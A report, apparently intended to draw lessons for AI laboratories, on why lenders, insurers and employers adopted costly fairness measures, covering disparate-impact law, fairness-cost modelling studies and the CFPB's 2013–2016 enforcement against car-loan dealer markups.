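# What Made Lenders, Insurers and Employers Adopt Costly Fairness Measures, and What It Suggests for AI Laboratories

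## Costly fairness measures and how to tell why a firm adopted one

Lenders, insurers and employers sort people by predicting who will repay a loan, make claims or do a job well. The predictions are often less favourable on average for one race, sex or age group than for another, and over the past fifty years some firms have changed their methods to narrow the gap. Such a change is a costly fairness measure if it makes outcomes more equal between groups and lowers the firm's predictive accuracy, revenue or profit.

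The reasons a business accepts the cost of a fairness measure also matter outside lending, insurance and employment. Companies that build advanced AI systems sometimes have to choose between a safer course and a faster or more lucrative one, but their record covers only a few years. The records of lenders, insurers and employers cover decades, including periods when outside pressure rose and when it fell.

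### How a prediction becomes a decision

*Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2021), a report by the law firm Relman Colfax, describes how Upstart, an American company, scores loan applicants for banks. Upstart first rejects anyone who doesn't meet at least one partner bank's minimum requirements, such as a certain credit score. A machine-learning model then estimates how likely each remaining applicant is to default or to repay early, and a pricing engine turns those estimates into an interest rate. Applicants get an offer if their rate is within at least one eligible bank's maximum, and are refused otherwise.

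Insurers rely more on pricing. They group customers by characteristics such as age, sex or address, called rating factors, and estimate what each group will cost. If 5% of the drivers in a group crash in a year and the average claim is $8,000, claims average $400 per driver. The insurer adds its expenses and a margin to set the price.

Employers' methods are looser, with some steps producing a number and a cutoff and others only an impression. Hiring an administrative assistant may involve an application form, a written test, a medical examination, a background check and an interview with a supervisor. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces the law against job discrimination, counts all of these as selection procedures in its official questions and answers, *Uniform Employee Selection Guidelines Interpretation and Clarification*.

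Equal outcomes can cost a lender money. Suppose a lender earns $100 on each loan a customer repays and loses $900 on each default. It breaks even on an applicant with a 10% chance of default, so it approves everyone below that line, which in this example means 600 of 1,000 white applicants and 480 of 1,000 Black applicants. The lender could equalise the numbers by lending to another 120 Black applicants, but all of them are above the line. If their average chance of default is 12%, the lender expects to earn $88 and lose $108 on each loan, so the 120 loans cost it $2,400. Turning away 120 white applicants just below the line would also equalise the numbers, but the lender would lose the profit on their loans.

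The arithmetic assumes that the lender's baseline model, the one it would use if it looked only at its chosen measure of performance, is as good as it could be, which may not be true. In *Less Discriminatory Alternatives*, on the Oxford Law Blogs, Talia Gillis, Vitaly Meursault and Berk Ustun describe a method that searches simple scoring models for ones with a smaller gap between groups and no loss of accuracy. On real consumer-finance data, they found that many existing models produced unnecessary gaps. A lender that switches to one of these better models helps its applicants at little or no cost to itself, so its example is poor evidence about what makes firms accept a cost.

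The cost also depends on what competitors do. Suppose young men cost a car insurer $600 a year in claims and young women $400, and one insurer starts charging both $500. Women leave for rivals that still charge them $400, men arrive, and the insurer collects $500 from customers who cost it $600. If every insurer drops sex as a rating factor at the same time, women can't get a lower price elsewhere, and most of the loss disappears.

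### The law on unequal treatment and unequal results

American law separates two kinds of discrimination. The first, disparate treatment, means treating people differently because of a protected characteristic such as race or sex, or because of a close proxy, a permitted variable that carries much of the same information. It doesn't require hostility. A lender that enters race or a close proxy for it into its scoring formula breaks the law even if its only reason is to improve the predictions.

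Disparate impact occurs when a neutral rule disadvantages a protected group more than others. The Supreme Court recognised it in 1971 in *Griggs v. Duke Power*, where an employer required a high-school education or a passing score on a general intelligence test. Both requirements disproportionately excluded Black applicants, and neither had much to do with the job. The Court held them unlawful although the lower courts had found no intent to discriminate.

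Three federal statutes matter most. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 covers employment, and its text has included a disparate-impact test since 1991. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 covers every aspect of a credit transaction. However, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which writes its rules, declared in April 2026 that the act does not cover disparate impact, according to the bureau's page on *12 CFR Part 1002*. The Fair Housing Act of 1968 covers housing and home loans, and the Supreme Court confirmed in 2015 that people can bring disparate-impact claims under it. The states are the main regulators of car and life insurance sold to individuals, and their rules differ.

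The U.S. Code's *Scope of prohibition* has an odd exception for age in lending. A lender may use age in a statistically sound scoring system, but may not count an elderly applicant's age against that person. Congress in effect wrote a small fairness measure into the scoring formula that applies regardless of the data on elderly borrowers.

An impact claim proceeds in three steps:

1. The person complaining shows that a particular practice has an unequal effect on a protected group.
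2. The firm shows that the practice serves a legitimate business need. In lending, picking out people who are likely to repay is such a need. Under Title VII the employer has to prove that the practice is "job related" and "consistent with business necessity".
3. The person complaining can still win by showing that a less discriminatory alternative exists, meaning another rule or model that serves the same need with a smaller gap between groups, and that the firm has refused to adopt it.

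Gillis and her co-authors note that regulators have not said whether an alternative at step 3 must be as accurate as the baseline model or may be somewhat worse, and they list this among the points on which lenders need guidance. If it must be as accurate, step 3 never obliges a firm to adopt a costly fairness measure, because the firm can lose only over alternatives that sacrifice no accuracy. Any costs would then come from elsewhere, for instance from giving up a useful rule because the firm doubts it could prove the business need in court.

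Firms also can't take the most direct route to equal results. Title VII forbids employers to adjust test scores or use different cutoffs by race or sex, and the credit laws forbid using race as a variable in a model. The invented lender above could not lawfully set one cutoff for white applicants and another for Black applicants. It would have to make a change that applies to everyone, such as dropping a variable, which alters how applicants rank within each group as well as between groups. Narrowing the gap by the same amount this way will usually reduce accuracy more than separate cutoffs would.

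### Measuring the gap

The usual measure is the adverse impact ratio, which is one group's approval or selection rate divided by the comparison group's. If a firm approves 480 of 1,000 Black applicants and 600 of 1,000 white applicants, the ratio is 0.48 / 0.60 = 0.80.

That number is exactly the threshold in the four-fifths rule, which four federal agencies adopted in 1978 as part of their joint guidelines on employee selection. Under the rule, enforcers would generally treat a ratio below 0.80 as a sign of adverse impact. The lender just passes at 0.80, but it would have failed if it had approved 479 Black applicants.

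The EEOC stresses that the four-fifths rule is a rule of thumb, not a legal definition, and its examples show that the rule can mislead in both directions. An employer that hires three of 20 men and one of 10 women has a ratio of 0.67, but hiring one more woman would make the women's rate higher than the men's, so the agency would not act on those numbers alone. Now suppose that a ban on applicants with arrest records disqualifies 10% of Hispanic people and 4% of non-Hispanic white people nationwide. The ratio of those who pass is 0.94, well above the 0.8 threshold. But Hispanic applicants are two and a half times as likely to be disqualified, and with samples that large the agency would find adverse impact.

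The lender's ratio of 0.80 is not a safe harbour either, because chance would produce a gap of 12 percentage points between two groups of 1,000 less than once in a million times. A ratio below 0.80 only opens the inquiry and does not prove a violation. Relman Colfax found large approval gaps for Black applicants in Upstart's model, without adjusting for creditworthiness, and treated them only as a reason to look for alternatives.

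Running these calculations is a process measure, meaning testing, documentation or reporting that does not itself change a firm's decisions. Process measures require staff time and consultants' fees, but nobody gets a loan or a job because of them unless the firm acts on the results. Upstart took a process measure when it agreed to let an outside law firm test its model. Its decision to stop grouping colleges by their students' average admission-test scores changed the model's inputs, and so could change who got a loan and at what rate.

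A firm can sometimes use one kind of measure to avoid the other. Under the 1978 guidelines, only employers whose selection process had an adverse impact had to produce evidence that their tests predicted job performance. The studies needed to produce that evidence are expensive, so some employers must have found it cheaper to change whom they hired until the ratio of selection rates rose than to prove that their tests worked.

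### Five reasons a firm might act

A firm may adopt a costly fairness measure for any of these reasons:

1. The firm chose it. Its managers thought it right, or good business in the long run, and nobody outside had demanded it.
2. Someone sued, or made a believable threat to sue.
3. A regulator acted. It may have written a rule, carried out a compliance review (an inspection of the firm's practices without a lawsuit) or obtained a consent order, a settlement that binds the firm to set terms for a set time.
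4. The firm feared for its reputation with customers, staff, investors or the press.
5. A contract required it. For decades Executive Order 11246 attached equal-opportunity conditions to the business that firms did with the federal government.

Firms seldom adopt a fairness measure for only one kind of reason. They often sign settlements "voluntarily" when the alternative is a trial. Upstart changed its use of education data after talks with two advocacy groups, the NAACP Legal Defense Fund and the Student Borrower Protection Center, and a congressional inquiry. No court ordered the change, but reputation, the prospect of a lawsuit and the attention of Congress all gave the company reason to change, and it may also have had its own doubts.

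The threat of a lawsuit can change an employer's behaviour even if nobody sues. New Haven, Connecticut, threw out the results of a promotion exam for firefighters after white candidates outscored the others, because the city feared a disparate-impact claim. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) the Supreme Court held that the city had too little evidence to justify that fear, and that discarding the results was disparate treatment. *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, relies on the case to argue against the law, on the grounds that the risk of liability pushes employers into decisions based on race. Defenders of the law would hardly deny that employers respond to the risk, and they regard much of that response as the law's purpose. One city's behaviour can't establish how common the response is.

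An employer may also have a reason to settle that is unrelated to guilt. Title VII limits later challenges to a hiring practice that carries out a consent judgment, at least by people who had notice and a chance to object. An employer that already wanted to change its hiring, but worried about a suit like the firefighters', could find it convenient to make the change under a court order. The lawsuit would then appear to have caused a change the firm was willing to make anyway.

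### Three questions to put to each case

To tell why a firm adopted a measure, it helps to ask whether the measure was shown to be costly, what happened just before the firm adopted it, and what happened when the pressure ended.

The best evidence of cost is a comparison of the old and new models on the same applicants, or a fall in revenue that similar firms did not share. Even a careful comparison is incomplete, because lenders don't learn whether the people they refused would have repaid, and employers never see the work of the people they didn't hire. Firms' own statements can also be unreliable, since a company has reason to exaggerate the cost of an alternative when defending itself in court and to call its fairness work free in its marketing. A well-documented cost rules out the possibility that greater equality was a by-product of a better model, but it doesn't show who or what made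 the firm pay.

Timing can help show why a firm adopted a measure. If a lender changes its pricing two months after an agency opens an investigation, the investigation probably contributed. But a firm may also act early because it expects a lawsuit, so the absence of an earlier investigation doesn't establish that the choice was voluntary. Agencies also tend to notice firms in unusually bad years, and a more ordinary year tends to follow whether or not anyone intervenes, so an improvement after an investigation may not be a result of it. Comparing the firm with similar firms that faced no pressure addresses much of these problems.

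What a firm does after the pressure ends is often the most informative evidence of why it adopted a measure. Consent orders are useful here because they expire on a date fixed in advance. If the firm returns to its earlier practice, that is good evidence that the pressure had been holding the measure in place, unless the firm's business changed at the same time. If the firm keeps the measure, the reason is harder to determine. The firm may have come to believe in the measure or found it cheaper than it feared. Or the pressure may not have ended, since private plaintiffs and state officials can keep suing after a federal agency loses interest.

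All three questions can be asked only about recorded cases, and adoptions that follow an investigation are more likely to be recorded. Suppose 50 lenders adopt a costly measure, 40 of them unprompted and 10 after an investigation. All 10 investigated lenders appear in public orders, while only two of the others ever mention what they did. A reader of the record would find 12 cases and attribute 10 of them, or 83%, to enforcement, when the true share is 20%. The record can also understate the effect of enforcement, because a firm that changed its model for fear of a suit leaves no court file and may say it acted on principle. Evidence that covers a whole industry, including the firms that nobody investigated, is much less prone to either error.

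## What the measures cost: theory and modelling

A firm in a competitive market has a reason not to adopt a costly fairness measure alone. If it passes the cost on to its other customers, they can leave for a rival that hasn't adopted the measure. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) notes that, in theory, competing lenders that are indifferent to risk should set prices so that they expect the same return from every borrower. In practice, when a lender charges low-risk borrowers extra so that it can charge others less, the low-risk borrowers often leave to look for better terms.

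In insurance, a fairness measure also attracts high-risk customers to the firm. The car insurer in the earlier example, which charged young men and young women the same $500, breaks even on claims if it has equal numbers of each. Once women are only a quarter of its customers, the average claim is $550, so it has to raise its price to $550, and more women leave. Eventually it charges $600 and has only male customers, who pay what they would have paid if it had kept pricing by sex. Because of this process, which economists call adverse selection, an insurer acting alone can lose money on a fairness measure without making prices more equal.

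The argument is weaker where customers don't compare prices, or where a firm earns enough to absorb a small loss. It also assumes that narrowing the gap costs something, which isn't always true. Training involves arbitrary choices, such as which records go into the training sample, so developers can often train many models on the same data that are about equally accurate overall but approve different people. If some of these models also have smaller gaps between groups, a firm can pick one and give up little or nothing. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) goes further and claims that a model with disparate effects almost always has a less discriminatory alternative with no loss of performance.

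*Algorithmic UDAP* (2025) reports that lenders use different standards for how close an alternative model's performance must be to the baseline's. Some accept an alternative within one or two percentage points of the baseline on their chosen measure. Others accept one that falls within the baseline's margin of error, or one that is worse than the current model but better than the system the lender used before. The last standard could permit quite a large loss of performance. Upstart and the law firm that monitored it disagreed about how much accuracy the company should be willing to lose.

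Official guidance hasn't settled how much extra cost a firm must accept to adopt a less discriminatory alternative. Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, contrast two statements by the federal housing department. In 2020 it stressed that firms need not accept "materially greater costs" to adopt an alternative. In 2023 it said that an alternative would not fail simply because it cost somewhat more. In their reading, courts don't expect firms to bear significant costs but won't let them dismiss an alternative merely because it costs something.

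### The price of a smaller gap

Suppose a lender earns $400 on each loan a customer repays and loses $2,000 on each default. A loan to someone with default risk p has an expected profit of 400(1 − p) − 2,000p, which is positive when p is below 16.7%. The baseline model approves 600 of 1,000 applicants from group A and 480 of 1,000 from group B, and on average 8% of the people it approves will default. The average expected profit per loan is 0.92 × 400 − 0.08 × 2,000 = $208, so the expected profit on all 1,080 loans is $224,640.

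An alternative model applies a single rule to everyone but ranks some applicants differently. It approves 55 more people from group B, whose average default risk is 20%, and refuses 10 people from group A, whose average risk is 15%.

| | Baseline | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Approved from group A | 600 | 590 |
| Approved from group B | 480 | 535 |
| Adverse impact ratio | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| Expected profit | $224,640 | $219,840 |

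The lender expects to lose $80 on each of the 55 new loans, or $4,400 in all. It also gives up an expected $40 on each of the 10 people it now refuses, another $400. The alternative therefore costs $4,800, about 2.1% of profit.

The alternative model is also more accurate, if accuracy means the share of applicants it classifies correctly. Of the 55 people it adds, 44 would repay, so approving them corrects 44 mistakes and creates 11 new ones. Refusing the 10 people from group A reduces the number of correct decisions by seven on average. The net gain is 26 correct decisions among 2,000 applicants, or 1.3 percentage points. Profit falls anyway because a default costs five times as much as a repaid loan earns. A lender can thus call the same model better or worse depending on which measure it chose beforehand, and that choice also determines how useful a test for "near-equal" models is.

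A lender that cares only about money will adopt the alternative if keeping the baseline is likely to cost it more. If adoption removes the risk of a penalty altogether, the condition is:

chance of a penalty × size of the penalty > $4,800

The penalty has to exceed $48,000 if the chance of incurring it is 10%, and $480,000 if the chance is 1%. The penalty includes refunds, legal fees and lost business as well as any fine. If adoption only lowers the chance from 10% to 4%, the lender should count just the six-point difference, and the penalty has to exceed $80,000. When the chance is zero, no penalty is large enough, and the lender will adopt the alternative only if its managers want it for some other reason.

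These amounts grow with the number of applicants. A lender with 200,000 applicants a year would give up $480,000 every year, so a 1% annual chance of a penalty would justify the change only if the penalty were above $48 million.

Process measures complicate the calculation because they can be a cheaper way to reduce the same risk. Suppose a lender faces a 10% chance of a $60,000 penalty, an expected loss of $6,000. Adopting the alternative model for $4,800 is better than doing nothing. But if a $1,000 testing file would help the lender defend itself and halve the chance of a penalty, the expected loss falls to $3,000 and the total cost is $4,000. The lender then does best to compile the file and keep its baseline model.

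The $4,800 figure also holds only if the same people keep applying. If other lenders refuse people with a 20% default risk, more of those people will apply to the lender that doesn't, and every 100 more that it approves would cost it another $8,000.

### What modelling studies found

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) gave an early and much-cited estimate of the cost in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*. They used 301,536 credit scores from 2003 and counted people as defaulting if they fell at least 90 days behind on any account in the following 18 to 24 months. They then modelled a lender that profits from people with at least an 82% chance of not defaulting, and calculated its maximum profit under five rules.

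| Rule | What it requires | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum profit | A separate score cutoff for each racial group, set at the point where lending stops paying | 100% |
| Race-blind | One cutoff for everyone | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | The same approval rate in each group among people who would not default | 92.8% |
| Equalized odds | The same approval rates among people who would not default and, separately, among those who would | 80.2% |
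| Demographic parity | The same approval rate in each group overall | 69.8% |

Equalized odds is expensive because the lender must be as inaccurate about everyone as it is about the group with the least predictive scores. American lenders may not set cutoffs by race, so the realistic baseline is the race-blind rule. Compared with that rule, equal opportunity would cost the lender about 6.5% of its profit and demographic parity about 30%.

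These figures are not a forecast for any real lender. The three fairness rules depend on those unlawful cutoffs, and a lawful change would usually cost more. But the study held the credit score fixed, and a lender with better data or a better model could pay less. *Fairness in Credit Scoring* (2021) also criticised the study for offering little evidence on how equalized odds compares with other criteria.

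Hardt, Price and Srebro saw the cost to the lender as partly a good thing. A lender that predicts badly for a small group normally has little reason to improve, because the applicants it wrongly refuses bear most of the harm. Under equal opportunity, the lender bears it and can reduce it by predicting better. Economic modelling by Fu and co-authors in 2022 pointed the other way. *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* (Fang, Chen and Ansell, 2026) summarises it as showing that fairness requirements can weaken firms' incentive to invest in accuracy and end up harming the groups they are meant to protect. A better model makes the rule cheaper to satisfy, but the rule can also reduce the profit from having a better model. The disagreement is over which effect is larger, and the answer could differ between lenders. Neither argument is based on data about what lenders invested.

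FinRegLab, an American non-profit research group, ran tests closer to what lenders do. It worked with Stanford researchers to build credit-card lending models from a representative sample of a national credit bureau's records for 2009 to 2017. Companies that sell software for analysing such models then proposed fairer versions. In *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, Blattner, Stark and colleagues (2022) measured fairness by the adverse impact ratio, among other metrics, and performance by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen person who repays.

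Two of the proposals used a traditional method, dropping the variables that contribute most to the gap. Performance fell significantly and the gap barely narrowed. A likely reason is that credit data contains hundreds of closely related variables, so removing a few leaves most of the information in the model.

Automated searches narrowed the gap more and lost less accuracy, and they also worked on a second set of applicants with a different demographic makeup. One, which the researchers built themselves, trained models on a weighted mix of accuracy and a small gap, and changing the weights produced a range of models to choose from. Another tried many combinations of variables and settings without using race, leaving a compliance team to compare the results afterwards.

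More complex models generally beat simple ones on both fairness and accuracy, so a lender replacing an old, simple model could improve both. But among the complex models, Blattner and colleagues found that a smaller fairness gap eventually came with lower performance, so a lender that already has a good complex model probably faces a trade-off.

The results warrant some caution, because the participating companies sell the tools and JPMorgan Chase, a large lender, helped fund the project. The findings weren't flattering to every participant, though, since some had recommended dropping variables. FinRegLab's *Explainability & Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2023) also reports that lenders have hesitated to use some of the newer techniques, because these use data on race or sex in ways the traditional methods don't. So a method that reduces accuracy only slightly may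 still carry the risk of a disparate-treatment claim.

The cost also depends on which gap a lender tries to close. Fang and colleagues measured how much rejected mortgage applicants would have to change to be approved next time, so an applicant who needs $400 more income faces twice the burden of one who needs $200. Rejected women faced a larger burden than rejected men, even when the model passed the usual fairness tests. Penalising this difference during training cut it by more than half, with modest effects on prediction. A stricter version, which accounted for how a change in one variable affects others, cut it by over 90% but raised the expected losses on the loans. The lender's risk-adjusted return fell under both versions but stayed positive.

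### The limits of searching for a better model

A firm that doesn't want to search for a fairer model could argue that none of equal quality exists, or that finding one would take an impossible amount of work. Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas examined both objections in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024) and found them weak.

It is true that perfect predictions and equal approval rates conflict whenever the groups repay at different rates. Suppose that, of the invented lender's applicants, 850 of the 1,000 in group A and 800 of the 1,000 in group B would repay. With perfect foresight the lender would approve exactly those people and earn 1,650 × $400 = $660,000. The cheapest way to equalise the groups would be to turn away 50 good borrowers from group A, which would leave $640,000, or 97% of the maximum. Laufer and colleagues proved that the conflict binds only above this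 level. In their notation the threshold is:

U* = 1 − min(n₁/n₊, λn₂/n₋) × (b₁ − b₂)

Here n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the two groups, n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of people who would and would not repay, and b₁ and b₂ are the groups' repayment rates. The weight λ reflects the loss from bad approvals relative to the gain from good ones, and is about 1.06 for this lender. The formula gives 1 − 0.606 × 0.05 = 0.97.

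The baseline model earns $224,640, only 34% of the maximum, so in principle some rule would close the gap completely and earn just as much. The lender therefore can't tell a court that the conflict is mathematically unavoidable. But the proof allows the rule to select people by whether they will repay, which no lender knows in advance, so it doesn't show that the lender has a better rule it could use. Laufer and colleagues warn that such models may not be available or easy to find.

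Finding the least discriminatory model is provably NP-hard in general, so no known method is guaranteed to solve every large case efficiently. However, a firm with full information about its applicants could efficiently get as close to the best model as it liked. If the law requires an alternative to be noticeably better, rather than better by any amount, a firm that has come close faces little risk that a plaintiff with more computing power will find one.

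Plaintiffs also face a problem, because almost anyone can build a model that looks better on past data. For example, a rule that approves exactly those past applicants who repaid, and every new applicant, is perfectly accurate on the old data and has no gap in approval rates between groups on the new data, but it is useless for lending. Laufer and colleagues conclude that a court can't rely on measured performance alone and has to ask whether the plaintiff's alternative could reasonably be expected to do well on future applicants.

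They also tried simple searches on Adult, a standard dataset for predicting who earns over $50,000 a year. They retrained each type of model many times, picked the version with the smallest gap in selection rates out of 100 and checked it on fresh data. For decision trees, the gap shrank by 4.5 percentage points with no statistically significant loss of performance. For random forests, which combine many decision trees, it shrank by about one point or less, and performance improved. For logistic regression, a standard method in lending, it shrank by 1.7 points and performance fell by a similar amount. On a smaller German credit dataset with little gap to begin with, the searches made no significant difference.

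The model that looked fairest during the search often wasn't the fairest on fresh data, even on the Adult dataset. An honest firm will sometimes reject a model that later proves less discriminatory, so such a rejection is poor evidence of bad faith.

Hays and colleagues argue that a firm may reasonably stop searching for a fairer model once the expected benefit of training another falls below its cost. They devised a procedure that lets a firm prove, with high probability, that it has reached that point. On public data covering income, employment and mortgages, the gap between groups often varied by around 20% from one retrained model to another, while accuracy usually varied by less than 5%. After about 60 models, each additional one narrowed the gap by only hundredths of a percent. Training cost about $0.00004 per model.

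Lenders would probably gain less and pay more than these experiments suggest, because the experiments used samples of 3,000 people and lenders may have millions of records. Hays and colleagues expect larger samples to produce models that differ less from each other and cost more to train. A thorough search within one type of model can also require technical expertise. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) therefore proposes comparing different types first as a cheaper way to begin. Even so, if a few dozen attempts can find a noticeably smaller gap at almost no cost, competition can't explain why a lender didn't try.

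### A lender that earned less from Black borrowers

Even if fairness measures lower profit, lower profit on a disadvantaged group does not always mean that the lender chose to be fair. Coots and colleagues studied a case where it did not. They obtained records of 79,251 three-year personal loans that a large American online lending platform made in 2019, including every variable in the platform's risk model, and calculated the annual return on the money lent to each group. Loans to Black borrowers returned 7.7%, against 8.3% to 8.8% for white, Hispanic and Asian borrowers. Loans to men returned 8.3% and loans to women 9.1%.

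The platform earned less from Black borrowers than from others, though it had not aimed to. It set a target return for each loan, with higher targets for riskier borrowers, and its average target for Black borrowers was among the highest of any group.

The difference in returns seems to arise mainly because the platform's model misjudged risk. The platform wouldn't share its risk scores, so Coots and colleagues trained their own model on the same variables, without race or gender. It underestimated how often Black borrowers would default and slightly overestimated how often women would. The platform's own prices fit this pattern, because among borrowers paying the same interest rate, Black borrowers defaulted more often than white borrowers, and women less often than men. To check whether Black borrowers were simply better at shopping around, the researchers simulated every approved applicant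 accepting the first offer, and the difference in returns remained.

The results for women are further evidence against a deliberate policy. The same model that undercharged Black borrowers charged women more than their risk justified, which a lender giving up profit for fairness would be unlikely to do.

Adding race and gender to the model corrected the errors. Overall performance hardly changed, with AUC rising from 0.665 to 0.667, but the approval rate for Black applicants fell by three percentage points and their average interest rate rose by 0.8 points. The law bars lenders from making that change, and this also helps explain how the difference could persist despite competition. A rival can't use gender to find the overcharged women and offer them a better price, because the same law applies to every lender.

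The audit covers one platform and tests its prices but not its refusals. It also relies on estimates of each borrower's race, which may make the gaps look smaller than they are. But it shows that a lender can earn less from a group for reasons nobody at the company chose.

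## Car loans before, during and after federal enforcement

Starting in 2013, federal regulators pressed American car lenders to change a practice that left Black, Hispanic and Asian borrowers paying more interest than white borrowers with similar credit. Some lenders gave up revenue to change it. The pressure eased in late 2017 and 2018, and at least two of those lenders then went back to the old practice or announced they would loosen their limits on it. Economists have measured what borrowers paid before and after enforcement began.

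### How a dealer sets the interest rate

Many Americans borrow for a car through the dealer who sells it, an arrangement known as indirect lending. Butler, Mayer and Weston (2021), in *Racial Discrimination in the Auto Loan Market*, describe the usual steps:

1. The buyer chooses a car and applies for a loan at the dealership.
2. The dealer sends the application to a lender, or to several. It includes the buyer's name and address but not their race.
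3. A lender that wants the loan replies with a buy rate, the lowest interest rate it will accept. The rate reflects the buyer's credit score and other signs of risk, and the buyer doesn't see it.
4. The dealer offers the buyer a loan at the buy rate or above it. The difference is the dealer markup.
5. If the buyer accepts, the dealer sells the loan to the lender within a few days, and the two share the extra interest. The dealer usually keeps about 70%.

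Lenders typically limit the markup to between 2 and 2.5 percentage points. On a five-year loan of $25,000 with a buy rate of 3.86%, a two-point markup costs the buyer nearly $1,400, of which the dealer keeps about $960.

Two buyers with the same buy rate can pay quite different rates. The Chicago Fed's *Evidence of Racial Discrimination in the $1.4 Trillion Auto Loan Market* (2023) summarises economist Jonathan Lanning's study of millions of indirect loans from 2008 to 2013. The average markup was 0.21 percentage points higher for Black borrowers than for white borrowers. The most common markup was zero for white borrowers and the maximum for Black borrowers.

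Dealers don't have to disclose the markup, and most buyers never learn that it exists. Black and white customers paid virtually the same price for the same car, so differences in bargaining skill probably don't explain the gap. Lanning attributes the gap to prejudice among dealers, because it was wider in states where surveys found more prejudice. A lender that isn't prejudiced can still contribute to the gap by letting dealers choose the rate and paying them more for choosing a higher one.

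The buy rate already accounts for the lender's estimate of the buyer's risk, so limiting or abolishing the markup did not make the lender's predictions less accurate. The lender did lose revenue, because it gave up its share of the markup. It also risked losing loans, because a dealer who earned less from one lender could sell its loans to another.

### The bulletin and the four orders

Congress had exempted most car dealers from supervision by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), so the bureau held lenders responsible instead. In its bulletin of 21 March 2013, *Indirect Auto Lending and Compliance with the Equal Credit Opportunity Act*, the bureau reasoned that a lender that sets a buy rate and agrees to purchase the loan probably takes part in the credit decision, so it can be liable if its markup policy produces racial gaps. This reading relied partly on disparate impact, which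 the bureau no longer recognises in credit cases. The bureau recommended that lenders either control and monitor markups or abolish them and pay dealers some other way, such as a flat fee for each loan.

The CFPB had already begun its first large case, an examination of Ally, one of the largest indirect car lenders, in September 2012. In December 2013 the CFPB and the Justice Department ordered Ally to pay $80 million to more than 235,000 minority borrowers, or about $340 each, and $18 million in penalties. Three more orders followed.

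| Lender | Date | Payment to borrowers | Change to markups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ally | December 2013 | $80 million | Monitor them and repay borrowers each year until the gaps close, or abolish them |
| Honda's lending arm | July 2015 | $24 million | Limit cut from 2.25 points to 1.25, and from 2 to 1 on loans over five years |
| Fifth Third Bank | September 2015 | $18 million | Limit cut from 2.5 points to 1.25, or 1 on loans over five years |
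| Toyota's lending arm | February 2016 | Up to $21.9 million | Same as Fifth Third |

Only Ally paid a penalty for its car loans. The CFPB said it spared Honda, Fifth Third and Toyota a penalty because they were lowering their limits. The three lenders therefore had a financial reason to accept a lower limit, besides wanting to end an investigation. Toyota called its agreement voluntary and denied wrongdoing, and the agencies had not found that it discriminated intentionally. Honda disputed the agencies' method. Kenneth Rojc, a lawyer who advises car lenders, told Auto Finance News that reputation was a key concern for companies like Honda and that they were settling such cases "in the boardroom, not in the courtroom". The orders don't show how much each consideration mattered.

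Most lenders that were not under an order kept markups. Chicago-based BMO Harris switched to flat fees in April 2014, and North Carolina-based BB&T followed in July 2015. Hornblass, a journalist at the same trade publication, reported that when BMO moved, Nissan's compliance chief said he was glad that someone other than Nissan had "stepped up to be a guinea pig". Ally and its main competitors monitored their dealers more strictly instead of switching to flat fees. *Five Years Later* (2018), a legal commentary on the bulletin from Financial Services Perspectives, reports that lenders dropped some dealers and that others changed how they marked up loans.

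Monitoring is normally a process measure, but here it could affect prices. A dealer that risked losing a lender had a reason to make its prices more even, and Ally had to pay refunds for any gaps that remained.

### What happened to borrowers' rates

Car lenders generally may not ask applicants for their race, so researchers usually have to infer it. Butler, Mayer and Weston instead used mortgage data, because mortgage lenders must report each applicant's race to the federal government.

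They started with a random 1% sample of American credit files and matched the mortgages in it to federal data on six details: year, neighbourhood, amount, whether the loan was for a purchase or a refinancing, whether a government programme backed it, and which government-linked company, if any, had bought it. These details uniquely identify 89% of the mortgages in the federal data, and the researchers found a match for 69% of the mortgages in their credit files. This gave them the race and credit history of about 79,000 white, Black and Hispanic people a year from 2005 to 2017.

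The interest rate tests use a smaller sample because the credit files contained the necessary payment data only from 2011. The sample has 25,697 car loans, 4,874 of them to Black or Hispanic borrowers. Over the whole period, these minority borrowers paid interest rates 0.70 percentage points higher than white borrowers with similar credit scores, incomes and loans. The difference cost the average minority borrower about $410 in present value.

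Butler and colleagues estimated the effect of enforcement with a difference-in-differences design, which compares the changes in two groups' outcomes. For example, if white borrowers' rates fell by 10 basis points after 2013 and minority borrowers' rates fell by 59, the estimated effect would be 49 points, because the design subtracts changes that affect both groups equally, such as cheaper credit across the economy. After adjusting for differences between borrowers and loans, they found that the extra interest minority borrowers paid fell from 84 basis points in 2011–2013 to 35 in 2014–2017, a drop of 58%.

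The gap showed no major trend in the years before enforcement, then fell sharply between 2013 and 2014. The fall was concentrated in the quarter of counties where non-banks, such as manufacturers' lending arms, had the largest share of car lending. These lenders mostly lend through dealers. Elsewhere the fall was small and statistically insignificant. A nationwide decline in prejudice should have narrowed the gap in the other counties too.

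Only Ally was under a public order in 2014, and the first order to cut the limit on markups came in July 2015. The early drop came before the lower limits, so it must have come mostly from Ally's own changes, from lenders that feared being next, or from some cause unrelated to the regulators.

### Were the higher rates covering higher risk?

If minority borrowers had been riskier in ways the data didn't capture, they should have defaulted more often than comparable white borrowers. Butler and colleagues followed loans made up to 2015 for at least two years and found no sign of this. Minority borrowers with weak (subprime) credit were 2.3 percentage points less likely to default than comparable white borrowers, and the difference across all borrowers was statistically insignificant. The same minority applicants did no worse than comparable white applicants with credit-card lenders, which mostly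 decide by algorithm.

Lenders might also have responded to lower rates by refusing more minority applicants. The researchers couldn't see individual refusals, so they counted applicants as approved if they opened a car loan during the year. By that measure, minority applicants were 1.8 percentage points less likely to be approved than comparable white applicants before enforcement and 1.2 points less likely afterwards. The gap narrowed, though not by a statistically significant amount, so lenders could evidently still make these loans without the extra interest.

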